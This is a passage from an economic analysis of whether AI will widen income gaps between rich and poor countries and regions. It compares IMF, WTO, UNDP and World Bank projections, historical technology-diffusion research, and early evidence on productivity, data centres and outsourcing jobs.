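The projected output gains follow the same order as the readiness scores, but they also depend on exposure. Average exposure, weighted by each sector's share of output, is about 0.66 for the United States, 0.41 for China and 0.39 for low-income countries. China therefore gains less than the United States mainly because it has more factory work, which is less exposed. Low-income countries gain less than China almost entirely because their readiness is lower.

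By the same rough calculation, the productivity gain in the United States is nearly four times that in low-income countries, but the output gain is only twice as large. The model's trade and investment links presumably pass some of the benefit on to poorer countries. In the high case, a country that starts out ten times as rich as a low-income country would end up about 10.3 times as rich.

In the model, exchange rates would offset part of even this small change. AI raises productivity most in rich countries' local services, such as health care and education, which makes those services cheaper relative to other goods. The dollar then loses value, especially against the currencies of poorer countries, so the gap measured in dollars at market rates would widen by less than the gap in output. But the model leaves out foreign ownership of companies, so it misses AI profits that flow from poor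 countries to American shareholders.

Cerutti and colleagues also ran the high case with different inputs. In one run, they halved the productivity gains of low-income and emerging economies other than China to represent restricted access to chips and data. The American output gain became more than three times that of low-income countries. In another run, they raised each poorer group's readiness to the level of its best-prepared member. Emerging Asia's score, for example, rose from 0.50 to 0.63, which increased its productivity gain by about a quarter. The gap with the United States narrowed but remained large, partly because 0.63 is still well below the American score.

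### The WTO's four scenarios

Projected gains are larger in the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025), which estimates how much higher output would be in 2040 with AI than without it. One reason is that the WTO based the average productivity gain on Aghion and Bunel's median estimate, equivalent to 0.68 percentage points a year. It varied the gain by sector and country according to how exposed jobs are to AI and the quality of digital infrastructure, which it measured with the IMF's index.

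They also assumed that AI would make trade cheaper. The WTO's *Making trade and AI work together to the benefit of all* (2026) gives some of the assumptions, such as a 25.5% cut in translation costs and a 19.5% cut in logistics costs. Both figures come from a survey that asked firms how much AI might save them, which is weak evidence of what it will save. About half of the projected growth in world trade depends on such cuts.

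In the "tech divergence" scenario, AI mainly helps high-skilled workers, and weak infrastructure holds poorer countries back. Output rises by 13.7% in high-income economies and 7.6% in low-income ones. In the "policy catch-up" scenario, countries with weaker digital infrastructure close half of their gap with the leaders, and the gain in low-income economies rises to 11.0%.

However, according to an article on eTrade for all, a website about digital trade and development, that scenario also shifts from "advanced AI", which mostly benefits high-skilled workers, to "basic AI", which does more for people with fewer skills. Rich countries rely more on high-skilled workers, so their gain falls to 12.2%. The gap between the two groups' gains shrinks from 6.1 percentage points to 1.2, and nearly a third of that reduction comes from rich countries gaining less.

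Low-income countries gain more than rich ones only in the "tech catch-up" scenario, where they gain 15.3% and rich countries gain 12.4%. This scenario also assumes that countries partly catch up with the world's most productive region on the tasks that people do with AI. This assumption is a version of the levelling argument, which the Nigerian trial with health workers gives reason to doubt. Only about 5% of jobs in low-income countries are highly exposed to AI by the WTO's measure, so a 15.3% gain would require very large improvements in those jobs, or large benefits from cheaper trade and from less exposed work.

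In the fourth scenario, countries that are weak at producing AI services catch up, but low-income countries gain 11.0%, the same as under policy catch-up. The WTO explains that countries can import AI services and that the AI industry would make up only about 2% of world output by 2040. In this model, being able to use AI matters far more than producing it. This is compatible with the IMF's result on restricted access, because a country without its own AI industry loses little as long as others will sell to it.

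*Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025), the WTO staff paper behind these scenarios, similarly concludes that poorer countries can capture more of the gains with better digital infrastructure and wider use of AI.

### Estimates from UNDP and the World Bank

The UNDP report on a "next great divergence" draws on the IMF's readiness index and other economists' productivity estimates to argue that existing gaps will probably make AI's effects uneven. It suggests that AI could add two percentage points or more to annual growth. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) estimates that Southeast Asia could gain nearly $1 trillion over a decade.

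Two extra percentage points of growth a year would raise output by about 22% in ten years, while Cerutti and colleagues' high case gives 3.0% for emerging Asia and 3.5% for China. UNDP is far more optimistic about how much Asia could gain, but it also warns that countries there will diverge. It bases this warning less on the average gain than on existing inequality in Asia and the Pacific, where the richest country has about 200 times the income per person of the poorest.

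The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) considers three possible increases in productivity growth from AI between 2026 and 2039. The smallest is 0.6 percentage points a year, the midpoint of published estimates, and the next is one point. In the most optimistic case, global productivity grows by about 2.7% a year, compared with 0.8% without AI, which would make output around 30% higher by 2039 than it would be without AI.

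The World Bank assumed the same productivity gains for rich and poor countries, so these projections cannot show whether AI widens the gap between them. The Bank calls this assumption especially optimistic for developing economies and describes the projections as upper bounds. It notes that the few studies that estimate gains in developing economies, such as the IMF paper, generally find much smaller ones.

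### Comparing the projections

The table shows how much AI adds to output in each projection. The last column gives the change in the ratio of high to low incomes, calculated from the output gains.

| Projection | Period | Low-income | Middle-income | High-income | Change in income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerutti and colleagues, low case | 10 years | 0.9% | 1.0–1.2% | 1.8% (US) | +0.9% |
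| Cerutti and colleagues, high case | 10 years | 2.7% | 3.0–3.5% | 5.4% (US) | +2.6% |
| WTO, tech divergence | 2025–40 | 7.6% | 10.6% | 13.7% | +5.7% |
| WTO, policy catch-up | 2025–40 | 11.0% | 12.4% | 12.2% | +1.1% |
| WTO, tech catch-up | 2025–40 | 15.3% | 14.1% | 12.4% | −2.5% |
| World Bank, smallest gain | 2026–39 | about 9% | about 9% | about 9% | 0, by assumption |

In all the projections, AI raises output in every group of countries, but poorer countries gain less unless they catch up in some way. The projected effect on relative incomes is modest. Even under tech divergence, a low-income country could keep pace by growing just under 0.4 percentage points a year faster than it otherwise would.

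The absolute income gap widens in every case. If incomes start at $60,000 and $6,000, technology catch-up adds about $7,400 to the higher income and $900 to the lower.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the projections share many inputs. The IMF, the WTO and UNDP all used the IMF's readiness index. The IMF and the WTO also used the same index of which occupations AI affects, and both drew on Aghion and Bunel's estimates when choosing the size of the gain.

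### What readiness scores measure

The IMF's index covers 174 countries and averages four components: digital infrastructure; innovation and economic integration; human capital and labour market policies; and regulation and ethics. To calculate each component, the IMF puts a set of indicators on a common scale and averages them. The data come from official statistics and perception surveys from organisations such as the World Bank, the International Telecommunication Union and the World Economic Forum. Each component contributes at most 0.25 to the total. Digital infrastructure, for example, contributes 0.08 to Nigeria's total and 0.19 to that of the United States.

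Rich countries have more of nearly everything in the index, such as fast internet, research spending, educated workers and effective regulators. Multiplying productivity gains by the index assumes that countries with better infrastructure and institutions gain more from AI, so much of the finding that AI benefits rich countries more follows from that assumption.

The assumption is reasonable in general, but it is much less clear that gains rise in proportion to the score. At equal exposure, the formula gives a country that scores 0.35 half the productivity gain of one that scores 0.70, but an average of infrastructure and policy indicators has no natural scale that would justify this. If gains rose with the square root of the score, readiness would make the American productivity gain 1.5 times that of low-income countries, instead of 2.2 times.

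Scores also predict AI use imperfectly. Denmark scores 0.78 and Jordan 0.48, yet the share of people using AI was almost equal in the two countries in Microsoft's 2025 figures. The United States has one of the highest scores but ranks 21st in use, behind France, which scores 0.70. These comparisons do not refute the index, because use is not the same as productivity, but no one has tested the index against measured productivity gains. The WTO's projections depend on the index less than the IMF's do, because they use only its digital infrastructure component.

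Exposure raises a similar problem, because the size of the gap depends on where economists set the cutoff. The IMF counts occupations in the upper half of the exposure index. By that count, 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed, compared with 26% in low-income countries. The WTO counts only occupations in the top 30%, which lowers the shares to 30% and 5%. By contrast, the World Bank estimates that AI could make similar shares of jobs meaningfully more productive in high-income and developing countries. A model that used this measure would project much more equal gains.

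### AI that has outgrown the assumptions

The IMF and WTO projections rely on an occupational index from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The assumed cost savings also come from studies of older tools. Aghion and Bunel's figure of 40% draws on 2023 studies of writing, programming and customer support, in which people used AI as an assistant. Agents could affect many more tasks and save much more on each.

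In the IMF's formula, exposure and readiness determine which countries fall behind. More capable AI would not change the ranking of countries, because a larger benchmark raises every country's productivity gain in proportion, but it would make incomes diverge further. If every output gain in the high case were five times as large, the United States would gain 27% and low-income countries 13.5%, and the ratio of US income to theirs would rise by about 12%.

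The WTO's two catch-up scenarios are more vulnerable to progress in AI, because they assume that the basic tools in use in 2025 will keep bringing most of the benefits. Agents that do the work of skilled professionals may be closer to the "advanced AI" of the divergence scenario. Real wages rise for all skill groups in the WTO's scenarios, but if the AI industry grew beyond the assumed 2% of output, the wages and employment of medium- and high-skilled workers would fall. That would hurt workers more in rich countries, where more jobs are skilled.

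### Exposure in cities and regions

The IMF and WTO models do not divide countries into cities or regions. A common way to estimate regional effects is to map exposure to AI by combining each occupation's exposure score with the number of people in that occupation in each place.

In high-income economies, the WTO classifies 68% of high-skilled workers as highly exposed, compared with 12% of middle-skilled workers and fewer than 1% of low-skilled ones. Suppose a prosperous city's workforce is 50% high-skilled, 40% middle-skilled and 10% low-skilled, while a smaller town's is 20%, 60% and 20%. About 39% of the city's workers would be highly exposed, compared with 21% of the town's. Exposure maps based on office skills will therefore nearly always highlight prosperous cities.

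The same map of exposure can support opposite predictions. One projection counts exposed workers as exposed tasks and assumes that people use AI for half of those tasks, that it saves 25% of the cost, and that the labour share is 60%. Output then rises by 2.9% in the city and 1.6% in the town. If instead one in ten exposed workers loses a job and does not find another, 3.9% of the city's workers become unemployed, compared with 2.1% of the town's. Both could happen together, with the city's companies earning more while its unemployment rises.

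Oxford Economics treats exposure to AI as an opportunity and expects cities with strong professional services to gain most. To separate risk from opportunity, the WTO examined whether AI overlaps with an occupation's core abilities or its secondary ones. Automating core work is more likely to replace people, while automating side tasks can free them to specialise. Core abilities account for 73% of high-skilled workers' exposure but only 42% of low-skilled workers' exposure. This suggests that the most exposed cities face more disruption as well as larger gains.

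In its report, the WTO expects AI to strengthen the advantages of large cities and widen the gap with less urban regions. But its model projects that high-skilled wages will fall by 3% to 3.7% relative to low-skilled wages worldwide, because AI takes over more of the tasks of skilled workers. That would tend to narrow the wage gap between prosperous cities and other places.

Income from capital could still favour rich cities. The WTO projects that returns to capital will rise by about 14% relative to average wages worldwide, and by about 16% in high-income countries. If the people who own shares and data centres live mostly in rich cities, total income there could grow faster than elsewhere even as the wage gap narrows.

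## What earlier technologies did to gaps between places

Projections of AI's effects assume that countries with better infrastructure and institutions gain more from it. Earlier technologies offer a partial check on that assumption. Over the past two centuries, new technologies reached poor countries after shorter and shorter delays, but people there continued to use them much less than people in rich countries. Within the United States, poorer states had been catching up with richer ones for a century, and this ended around the time computers arrived.

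### Arrival and intensity of use

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 technologies in 139 countries, from mechanical spindles to the internet. They distinguished how many years a technology takes to reach a country after its invention (the adoption lag) from how much the country uses it after that (the intensity of use). For example, two countries may both have had telephones since 1900, but one may have a line for every household and the other a line for every village.

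Their data are yearly quantities, such as the number of telephone lines or the tonnes of steel from electric furnaces. Use typically climbs steeply after a technology arrives and then more slowly. Comin and Mestieri assumed that this curve has the same shape everywhere and fitted it to each country. In simplified form, it is

ln(use) = a + b × t + c × ln(t − τ − D)

t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. For any one technology, b and c are the same in all countries. A longer lag shifts a country's curve to the right, and a lower value of a shifts it down, which indicates less intensive use. The full version also adjusts for income, so that poor countries' lower demand for goods in general does not count as low intensity.

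| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag, years | Average intensity, as a share of the Western level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

The average adoption lag across all the technologies was 42 years. It shrank faster outside the West, by about 1.1% for each later year of invention, compared with 0.8% in Western countries (a group that includes Japan). But the gap in intensity of use widened. The trend line for non-Western countries falls from 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 to about 24% for one invented in 1983. The line explains only 11% of the variation, and the gap was wider for cars than for the internet, a later invention.

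Comin and Mestieri then put both trends into a model of economic growth to see how much of the income gap it could reproduce. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. On their figures, this ratio grew by a factor of 3.9, compared with 2.95 in the model, or about 75% as much. With other assumptions about the sources of growth, the model's ratio grew by a factor of between 2.5 and 3.3.

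In the model, adoption lags produced about half of the nineteenth-century income divergence. Shorter lags helped poorer countries in the twentieth century, but the gap in adoption intensity more than offset that benefit. If poorer countries' adoption intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial level relative to the West, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity diverged. Bad roads, scarce credit or hostile governments could limit a country's use of technology and also lower its income in other ways, so 75% is an upper estimate of what wider use alone would have achieved.

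A simpler measure gives similar results. In *World Technology Usage Lags*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito took ten technologies and 185 countries and calculated how many years earlier the United States had used each technology as intensively as each country did. Vietnam, for example, reached the 1980 American level of computers per person in 1994. These lags were often as long as the countries' lags in income per person. The Global South's lag of about three years in AI users is closer to a delay in when a technology arrives than to a delay in how intensively people use it.

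### Mobile networks

Mobile phones are the usual counter-example, because they spread quickly in countries that had few fixed telephone lines. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended Comin and Mestieri's method to 31 technologies. The additions included 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, which arrived after average lags of eight, seven and two years.

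Developing economies' intensity of use was 110% of that in advanced economies for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. For technologies invented before 1990, developing economies' intensity fell by 0.3% with each later year of invention. For the three mobile networks, the only later inventions in the data, it rose by 1.2% with each later year. Fink and colleagues see this as emerging convergence.

However, their data on these networks include everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Coverage cannot exceed 100% of the population, so countries must become more alike as they approach that limit. The 135% for 4G probably comes from the model's adjustments, since it cannot mean that a third more people have coverage in poorer countries. The estimates were precise and plausible enough to use for only 23 of the 110 countries with 2G data. In the same study, average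 intensity was about 43% of the advanced-economy level for mobile phones themselves and 44% for the internet.

The spread of mobile networks shows that a technology can arrive almost everywhere within a few years. It is much weaker evidence that people in poor countries then use the technology as much as people in rich countries do, or that their incomes rise as a result. Fink and colleagues note that digital technologies spread in the same years that poorer countries began to grow faster, but they do not claim that one caused the other.

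### Have poorer countries been catching up?

Whether AI would reverse a trend towards equality or continue one towards inequality depends on how incomes were changing before it arrived. For most of the twentieth century, the gap between Western countries and the rest of the world widened. Between 1913 and 2000, income per person grew at a median rate of 1.95% a year in Western countries and 1.02% elsewhere, according to the historical data that Comin and Mestieri used. Growth was slowest in Africa, at 0.90%, while Asia's rate was 1.70%.

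Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian argued in 2021 that this pattern had reversed in the mid-1990s, beginning a "new era" of unconditional convergence, in which poorer countries grow faster on average even without adjustment for schooling, investment or institutions. Fink and colleagues, citing this work, add that the change came from faster growth in poorer countries and not just from a slowdown in rich ones. In their first geographic report, Appel and colleagues cited similar findings by Kremer, Willis and You (2022) and warned that AI could undo this progress.

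The case for a lasting change is weaker. Three decades is short compared with nearly two centuries of divergence. Averages that count every country equally can also show convergence while some of the poorest countries fall further behind. The World Bank now says developing economies are in an era of weak growth.

Even strong convergence is slow. If poorer countries grew one percentage point a year faster than rich ones, a tenfold income gap would take about 70 years to halve. In the IMF and WTO projections where AI favours rich countries, that annual lead would be roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points smaller. This would slow convergence without ending it, but if the lead has already shrunk to a quarter of a point, the larger of these projections would turn convergence into divergence.

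### How new kinds of jobs spread across the United States

The most detailed evidence on how technologies spread inside one country comes from job advertisements. In *The diffusion of new technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025) searched American patents filed between 1976 and 2014 for phrases that did not exist before 1970. They kept the phrases that Wikipedia associates with a technology, leaving 1,286 technologies, including cloud computing, the smartphone and machine learning. They found 51 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned at least one of these technologies.

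For each technology, they compared the normalised shares of job advertisements in 917 urban areas. An area with 2% of the advertisements that mention smartphones and 1% of all advertisements has a normalised share of 2. They measured concentration by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of these shares divided by their mean. It is zero if the technology's jobs are spread in proportion to all jobs.

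For the technologies that company executives discussed most with investors, concentration started at 5.58 in the year of emergence, when patents mentioning the technology first surged. It then fell by 0.068 a year, a pace that would bring it to zero after 82 years. Kalyani and colleagues found a faster decline when they followed each technology over time instead of comparing older technologies with newer ones. That pace implies 54 years, which is the source of the often-quoted figure of 50 years. Both estimates extend a straight line far beyond the data, which become sparse after 30 years, when concentration had fallen by only about a third.

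Silicon Valley and the corridor between Boston and Washington produced 56% of the most commercially important technologies. The places that pioneered a technology began with far more than their share of its jobs, an advantage that would take about 34 years to disappear. It would take 45 years in occupations where most workers have degrees and 31 years in low-skilled jobs. Jobs using a technology spread fairly widely, while jobs researching, developing and producing it stay near where it was pioneered.

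Job advertisements do not show which jobs a technology destroys. Employers may also stop mentioning a technology once they expect everyone to know it, so it could look concentrated because only specialised employers still name it.

Anthropic compares AI's spread across American states with the 50-year figure and describes AI as spreading far faster. But Anthropic measures conversations with Claude, while Kalyani and colleagues counted job advertisements, including those for the people who build a technology. Those jobs spread most slowly, so some of the apparent difference in speed comes from comparing use with employment. Job advertisements that mention generative AI would be a closer comparison. The 50-year figure also excludes electricity and cars, because the study covers only technologies that emerged after 1976.

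### American incomes before and after computers

*Convergence Across States and Regions* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1991) traces personal income in American states back to 1880. *Why Has Regional Income Convergence in the U.S. Declined?* (Ganong and Shoag, 2017) reports that state incomes converged by 1.8% a year from 1880 to 1980. At that rate, a state 10% poorer than another grows about 0.18 percentage points a year faster, and the relative gap halves in 39 years. The ratio of Connecticut's income per person to Mississippi's fell from 4.37 in 1940 to 1.76 in 1980, according to *Land Use Regulations and Declining Convergence* (Fuller).

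Convergence then slowed. According to Ganong and Shoag's summary for the Cato Institute, the rate between 1990 and 2010 was less than half its earlier level, and there was almost no convergence in the years before the 2008 recession. Giannone (2017), in *Skill-Biased Technical Change and Regional Convergence*, estimated that wages in poorer cities caught up with those in richer cities by 1.4% a year from 1940 to 1980 and not at all from 1980 to 2010.

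Computers are one explanation, because they raised demand for people with degrees, who were already concentrated in certain cities. Between 1980 and 2000, employers adopted personal computers most intensively where college-educated workers were plentiful, and the extra pay for a degree rose most in the same cities. The extra pay also grew more in larger cities. In 1980, graduates' pay relative to that of people with only a high school education was about 1.3% higher in a city twice as large as another. By 2005–07, it was about 3.6% higher. Giannone's model combines the effect of technology with the clustering of firms and skilled workers.

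Ganong and Shoag instead blame high house prices for keeping low-skilled workers out of rich places. They tested this explanation by building a measure of housing regulation that varies by place and over time, and the results supported an important role for housing. Quintana explores a third explanation, competition from imports, which could have hurt some metropolitan areas more than others.

These explanations are compatible but have different implications for AI. If technology was the main cause, another technology that favours skilled cities could widen the gap again. If housing was the main cause, AI's effect will depend more on whether successful cities let people build homes. AI may also favour different workers than earlier technologies did, since the WTO's model projects that it will lower the pay of high-skilled workers relative to others.

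Ganong and Shoag calculated that convergence between states accounted for about 30% of the fall in hourly wage inequality from 1940 to 1980. If convergence had continued at the same pace, the rise in inequality from 1980 to 2010 would have been only about 10% smaller.

### How closely AI resembles these technologies

AI differs most from earlier technologies in how fast it arrives. According to Appel and colleagues, electricity took more than 30 years to reach American farm households after cities had it, and the personal computer took about 20 years to reach most homes. People can use a chatbot by typing or speaking on a phone or computer they already own. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70% of ChatGPT's traffic at launch, but only about 25% a month later. People with an internet connection therefore face almost none of the long adoption lags that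 helped rich countries pull ahead in the nineteenth century, though about a third of people in the Global South still lack a connection.

Intensity of use, the main source of divergence in the twentieth century, is a closer parallel for AI. A car is of little use without roads, fuel stations and mechanics. Factory owners gained little from just replacing a steam engine with a large electric motor. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took decades. Company-wide use of AI needs similar reorganisation, which firms in poorer countries are often less able to carry out.

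Some reasons for past gaps in how intensively countries used a technology apply less to AI. Cars and harvesters, which had some of the widest gaps, are expensive machines that each user has to buy, whereas the most expensive AI hardware sits in data centres and users can pay for small amounts of its use. The internet is probably the closest precedent, since people also reach it through a general-purpose device. It reached countries after only six years on average, but the average country still used it about half as intensively as Western countries. Chatbots could follow the same pattern, and the gap is likely to be wider and last longer for AI agents and company-wide systems, which depend more on reorganising work.

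## Output, wages and investment so far

AI has probably changed the income gap between rich and poor countries by less than 1% so far. In the second quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI was 12.6 percentage points higher in the Global North than in the Global South. In *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), workers who use AI in seven rich countries estimate that it saves them 5.8% of their working time on average. If every AI user were a worker who saved that much time and turned it into extra output, the North would have gained about 0.7% more than the South since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The real figure could be larger because people in rich countries use AI more heavily, but the many people who use AI only for homework or recipes make it smaller. Growth in most countries varies by more than 0.7 percentage points from one year to the next, so an effect this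 small does not stand out in national statistics.

### The United States and Europe

The best evidence compares the United States with Europe, which have a smaller gap in AI use but better statistics. Bick and colleagues found that 43% of American workers used AI, compared with 32% in six European countries. AI saved 2.3% of all working hours in the United States and 1.4% in Europe, counting non-users as saving nothing. If workers judged these savings correctly and used all the time productively, AI would have raised American output per hour by about 0.9% relative to Europe's.

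Bick and colleagues also tested whether industries that use more AI have become more productive. They compared growth in output per worker across industries in 29 European countries, after removing whatever was common to each country and to each industry. Where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher, output per worker grew 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points a year faster between 2022 and 2024. There was no such link between 2015 and 2019, so the industries using more AI were probably not just ones that had always grown faster. American industries showed a similar pattern. From these results, Bick and colleagues calculated that higher AI use could have raised American output per worker by about 3.2% relative to Europe's since late 2022.

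That figure is hard to believe. The gap in use is 11 points, so each additional user would have to produce 29% more, five times the saving that users report. It would also mean that AI alone widened the American lead by about 1.2% a year, as much as all causes together did between 1995 and 2025, when output per hour rose by 88% in the United States and 30% in the euro area. The European data on AI use date from 2025, after the growth they are supposed to explain, so successful industries may have had more money to spend on AI. Bick and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

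Economists who look at the whole American economy see much smaller effects. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, conclude that AI has done little for productivity so far and that the recent pickup began before generative AI spread. Jason Furman, a former White House economist, told a Chinese business reporter that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, according to 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*. If the rest of the world had gained nothing, a gain of that size would raise the ratio between a rich country's income and a poorer one's from 10 to 10.05.

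Others doubt even that. In the same article, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD said that American labour productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity. The think tank CSIS reaches a similar view in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Measured labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5%, but the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for hours worked or for how intensively firms use their existing workers and machines.

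### Larger firms and richer regions

Studies of individual firms find clearer gains. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) uses data on more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. Successful firms can more easily afford AI, so simply comparing firms with and without it would be misleading. The study instead predicts each European firm's use of AI from the adoption rate of similar American firms, which doesn't depend on how well the European firm is doing. By this method, AI raised output per worker by 4% and did not reduce employment. The results could still be misleading if the types of firm that adopt AI most in America were growing faster in Europe for some other reason.

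The gains went mainly to medium and large firms, and firms benefited more when they also invested in software, data or training. Poorer countries may therefore benefit less, since most people there work for themselves or in very small businesses. Within Europe, 42% of Danish firms used AI in 2025, compared with 5% of Romanian firms. If each of these firms gained 4% and was otherwise typical, output per worker would have risen by 1.7% in Denmark and 0.2% in Romania, widening the gap between them by about 1.5%. This is a rough upper estimate, since many firms that say they use AI use it very little. The European Central Bank found that about 70% of euro area firms use AI to some degree but only 7% use it significantly.

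AI use by individuals is a poor guide to use by firms. Ireland had one of the highest shares of AI users in the world by Microsoft's count, but the ECB ranks its firms among the least likely in the euro area to use AI. Buarque, Casas and colleagues (2026) also found that workers use AI in many kinds of EU region, while firms' use and the invention of new AI technology cluster in rich regions with well-educated workforces. If the gains from AI depend on what firms do, they are likely to be spread less evenly than its users.

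There is little direct evidence on whether AI is already making regional incomes diverge. Oxford Economics reports that European regions with higher uptake have had faster productivity growth and weaker labour markets, but early adopters differ from other regions in many ways besides AI use. Bick and colleagues cite a study by Bonfiglioli and others that linked AI exposure to lower employment in American local labour markets between 2000 and 2020. That period predates generative AI, and the AI used then did different work.

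### Jobs and pay

The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs is among young Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks millions of workers through payroll records up to June 2026. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of job losses in the economy as a whole. These results are descriptive, and other changes in hiring could explain part of them.

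Jobs exposed to AI are most common in prosperous cities, so a lasting fall in entry-level hiring would hurt young people there first. But it could also hurt graduates from poorer regions, who often move to those cities for their first job.

Evidence from Denmark is less worrying. Researchers there linked surveys of chatbot use to official records of pay and hours, and ruled out effects larger than 2% on either after two years. Bick and colleagues also found no reliable link between AI use and employment in European or American industries. If AI were already raising pay in the places that use it most, Denmark would be one of the likelier places to see the effect.

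### Where the investment goes

The most visible economic effect of AI so far is company spending on it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened if this spending had followed its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending above the trend had reached 1.3% of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment came from abroad. Including the accompanying stock market boom doubles the estimated effect to about 0.6%. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large" and left them out of these estimates.

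S&P Global estimated a larger boost of about 0.5 percentage points for the second quarter of 2025, but it also counted software, research and power construction. Both estimates depend on what spending would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

By Furman's figures, extra spending on imported equipment is about one percent of GDP, or roughly $340 billion a year. That is more than India earns from all its technology exports. The main beneficiaries have been Taiwan and Mexico, with recent increases for Malaysia and South Korea, according to the World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* (2025). Taiwan and South Korea are already rich, and Mexico and Malaysia are middle-income.

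Exports also overstate what a country earns. When a factory in Mexico assembles servers from Taiwanese chips, Mexico earns only the value added there. If a foreign company owns the factory, part of the profit also goes abroad, which trade data don't show because they don't record who owns the producer.

The boom may also be drawing money away from other investment. American private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. In Furman's model, the extra demand raises interest rates, which makes borrowing more expensive for housebuilders and other firms. Poorer countries that borrow in dollars would also face higher rates, as theories of "uphill" capital flows predict, but Furman's estimates cover only the United States.

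### What data centres bring to the places that host them

American counties use tax breaks to compete for data centres. The gains are small relative to the investment, though economists disagree about how small. In *New evidence on data center employment effects*, published by Brookings, Bahar and Wright compared places that got a data centre with places where companies announced one and then cancelled it. Employment in data processing rose by 56% over ten years, but from such a small base that a typical county gained only 100 to 200 jobs. Wages did not change, and house prices rose by 2% to 5%.

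Yue and Zeng found much larger effects. They compared counties before and after their first data centre opened with similar counties that had none, as they explain in the Athens Independent's *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*. In the long run, employment rose by about 3.5% (about 1,750 jobs in a county with 50,000 workers) and wages by 5%.

The choice of comparison probably explains much of the difference. Bahar and Wright found that counties with data centres were already growing faster before the facilities arrived, so some of the growth in the other study may have happened anyway. But their own estimates are imprecise because they had only 52 cancelled projects for comparison. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) also found lasting gains in jobs and businesses in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, along with higher house and electricity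 prices and more water use.

The benefits of data centres depend heavily on location. According to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, Yue and Zeng found job growth in metropolitan counties but no measurable growth in rural ones, where unemployment fell slightly. Cities already have the contractors, engineers and suppliers a data centre needs, while rural counties have to bring them in. Electricity prices rose by about 5% where the researchers could measure them, so some rural residents may pay more for power and get little in return.

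These studies cover only the United States. If the same logic holds abroad, a data centre in a poor country would bring few jobs unless local firms could build and maintain it. It might still help in other ways, such as faster connections or tax revenue.

### Call centres and software services

Outsourcing in the Philippines is still growing, though it was supposed to be among the first industries to lose jobs to AI. It employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026), by the economist JC Punongbayan. These figures come from the industry association, and some other counts put employment at 1.3 million. Contact centres and business process services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing their total to 1.68 million.

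Hiring has been weaker than the industry hoped. Its original target was 2.5 million jobs by 2028, which would have required growth of 9.6% a year. The new best case is 2.14 million, or about 4% a year, close to the 3.7% achieved in 2025. Punongbayan attributes the change partly to the original target being unrealistic. Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, reports that revenue from service exports is still rising while employment growth slows. This pattern would be expected if AI let each worker handle more calls. American proposals to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad could also be slowing hiring.

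India's technology industry shows a similar gap between revenue and jobs. The industry body Nasscom expected revenue to grow by 6.1% to $315 billion and the workforce by 2.3% in the year to March 2026, Business Standard reported. Revenue per worker would therefore rise by about 3.7% before adjusting for inflation. But revenue had grown by 5.9% the year before with almost the same number of new jobs, so AI did not cause a sudden change.

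The five largest Indian IT firms added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 a year earlier (Das 2026, *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees*). The earlier figure was low mainly because Tata Consultancy Services had decided to lay off nearly 20,000 people. New graduates made up 60% to 65% of the net new hires, unlike in the United States, where young workers in jobs exposed to AI have fared worst.

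Prices may be a better early warning than jobs. IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026) reports that Indian IT firms face pricing pressure as well as disruption from AI, so part of India's productivity gain may be going to clients abroad. Business Today's *AI revenue is surging at Indian IT firms* (2026) discusses whether the firms' new AI income is extra business or only replaces older work. If a firm's AI revenue doubles from 5 to 10 while its total revenue rises from 100 to 103, its other revenue has fallen from 95 to 93.

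Such figures cannot show what would have happened without AI. An industry that grew by 4% might otherwise have grown by 8%, or it might have lost contracts that AI helped it keep.

### Why the data may miss an effect

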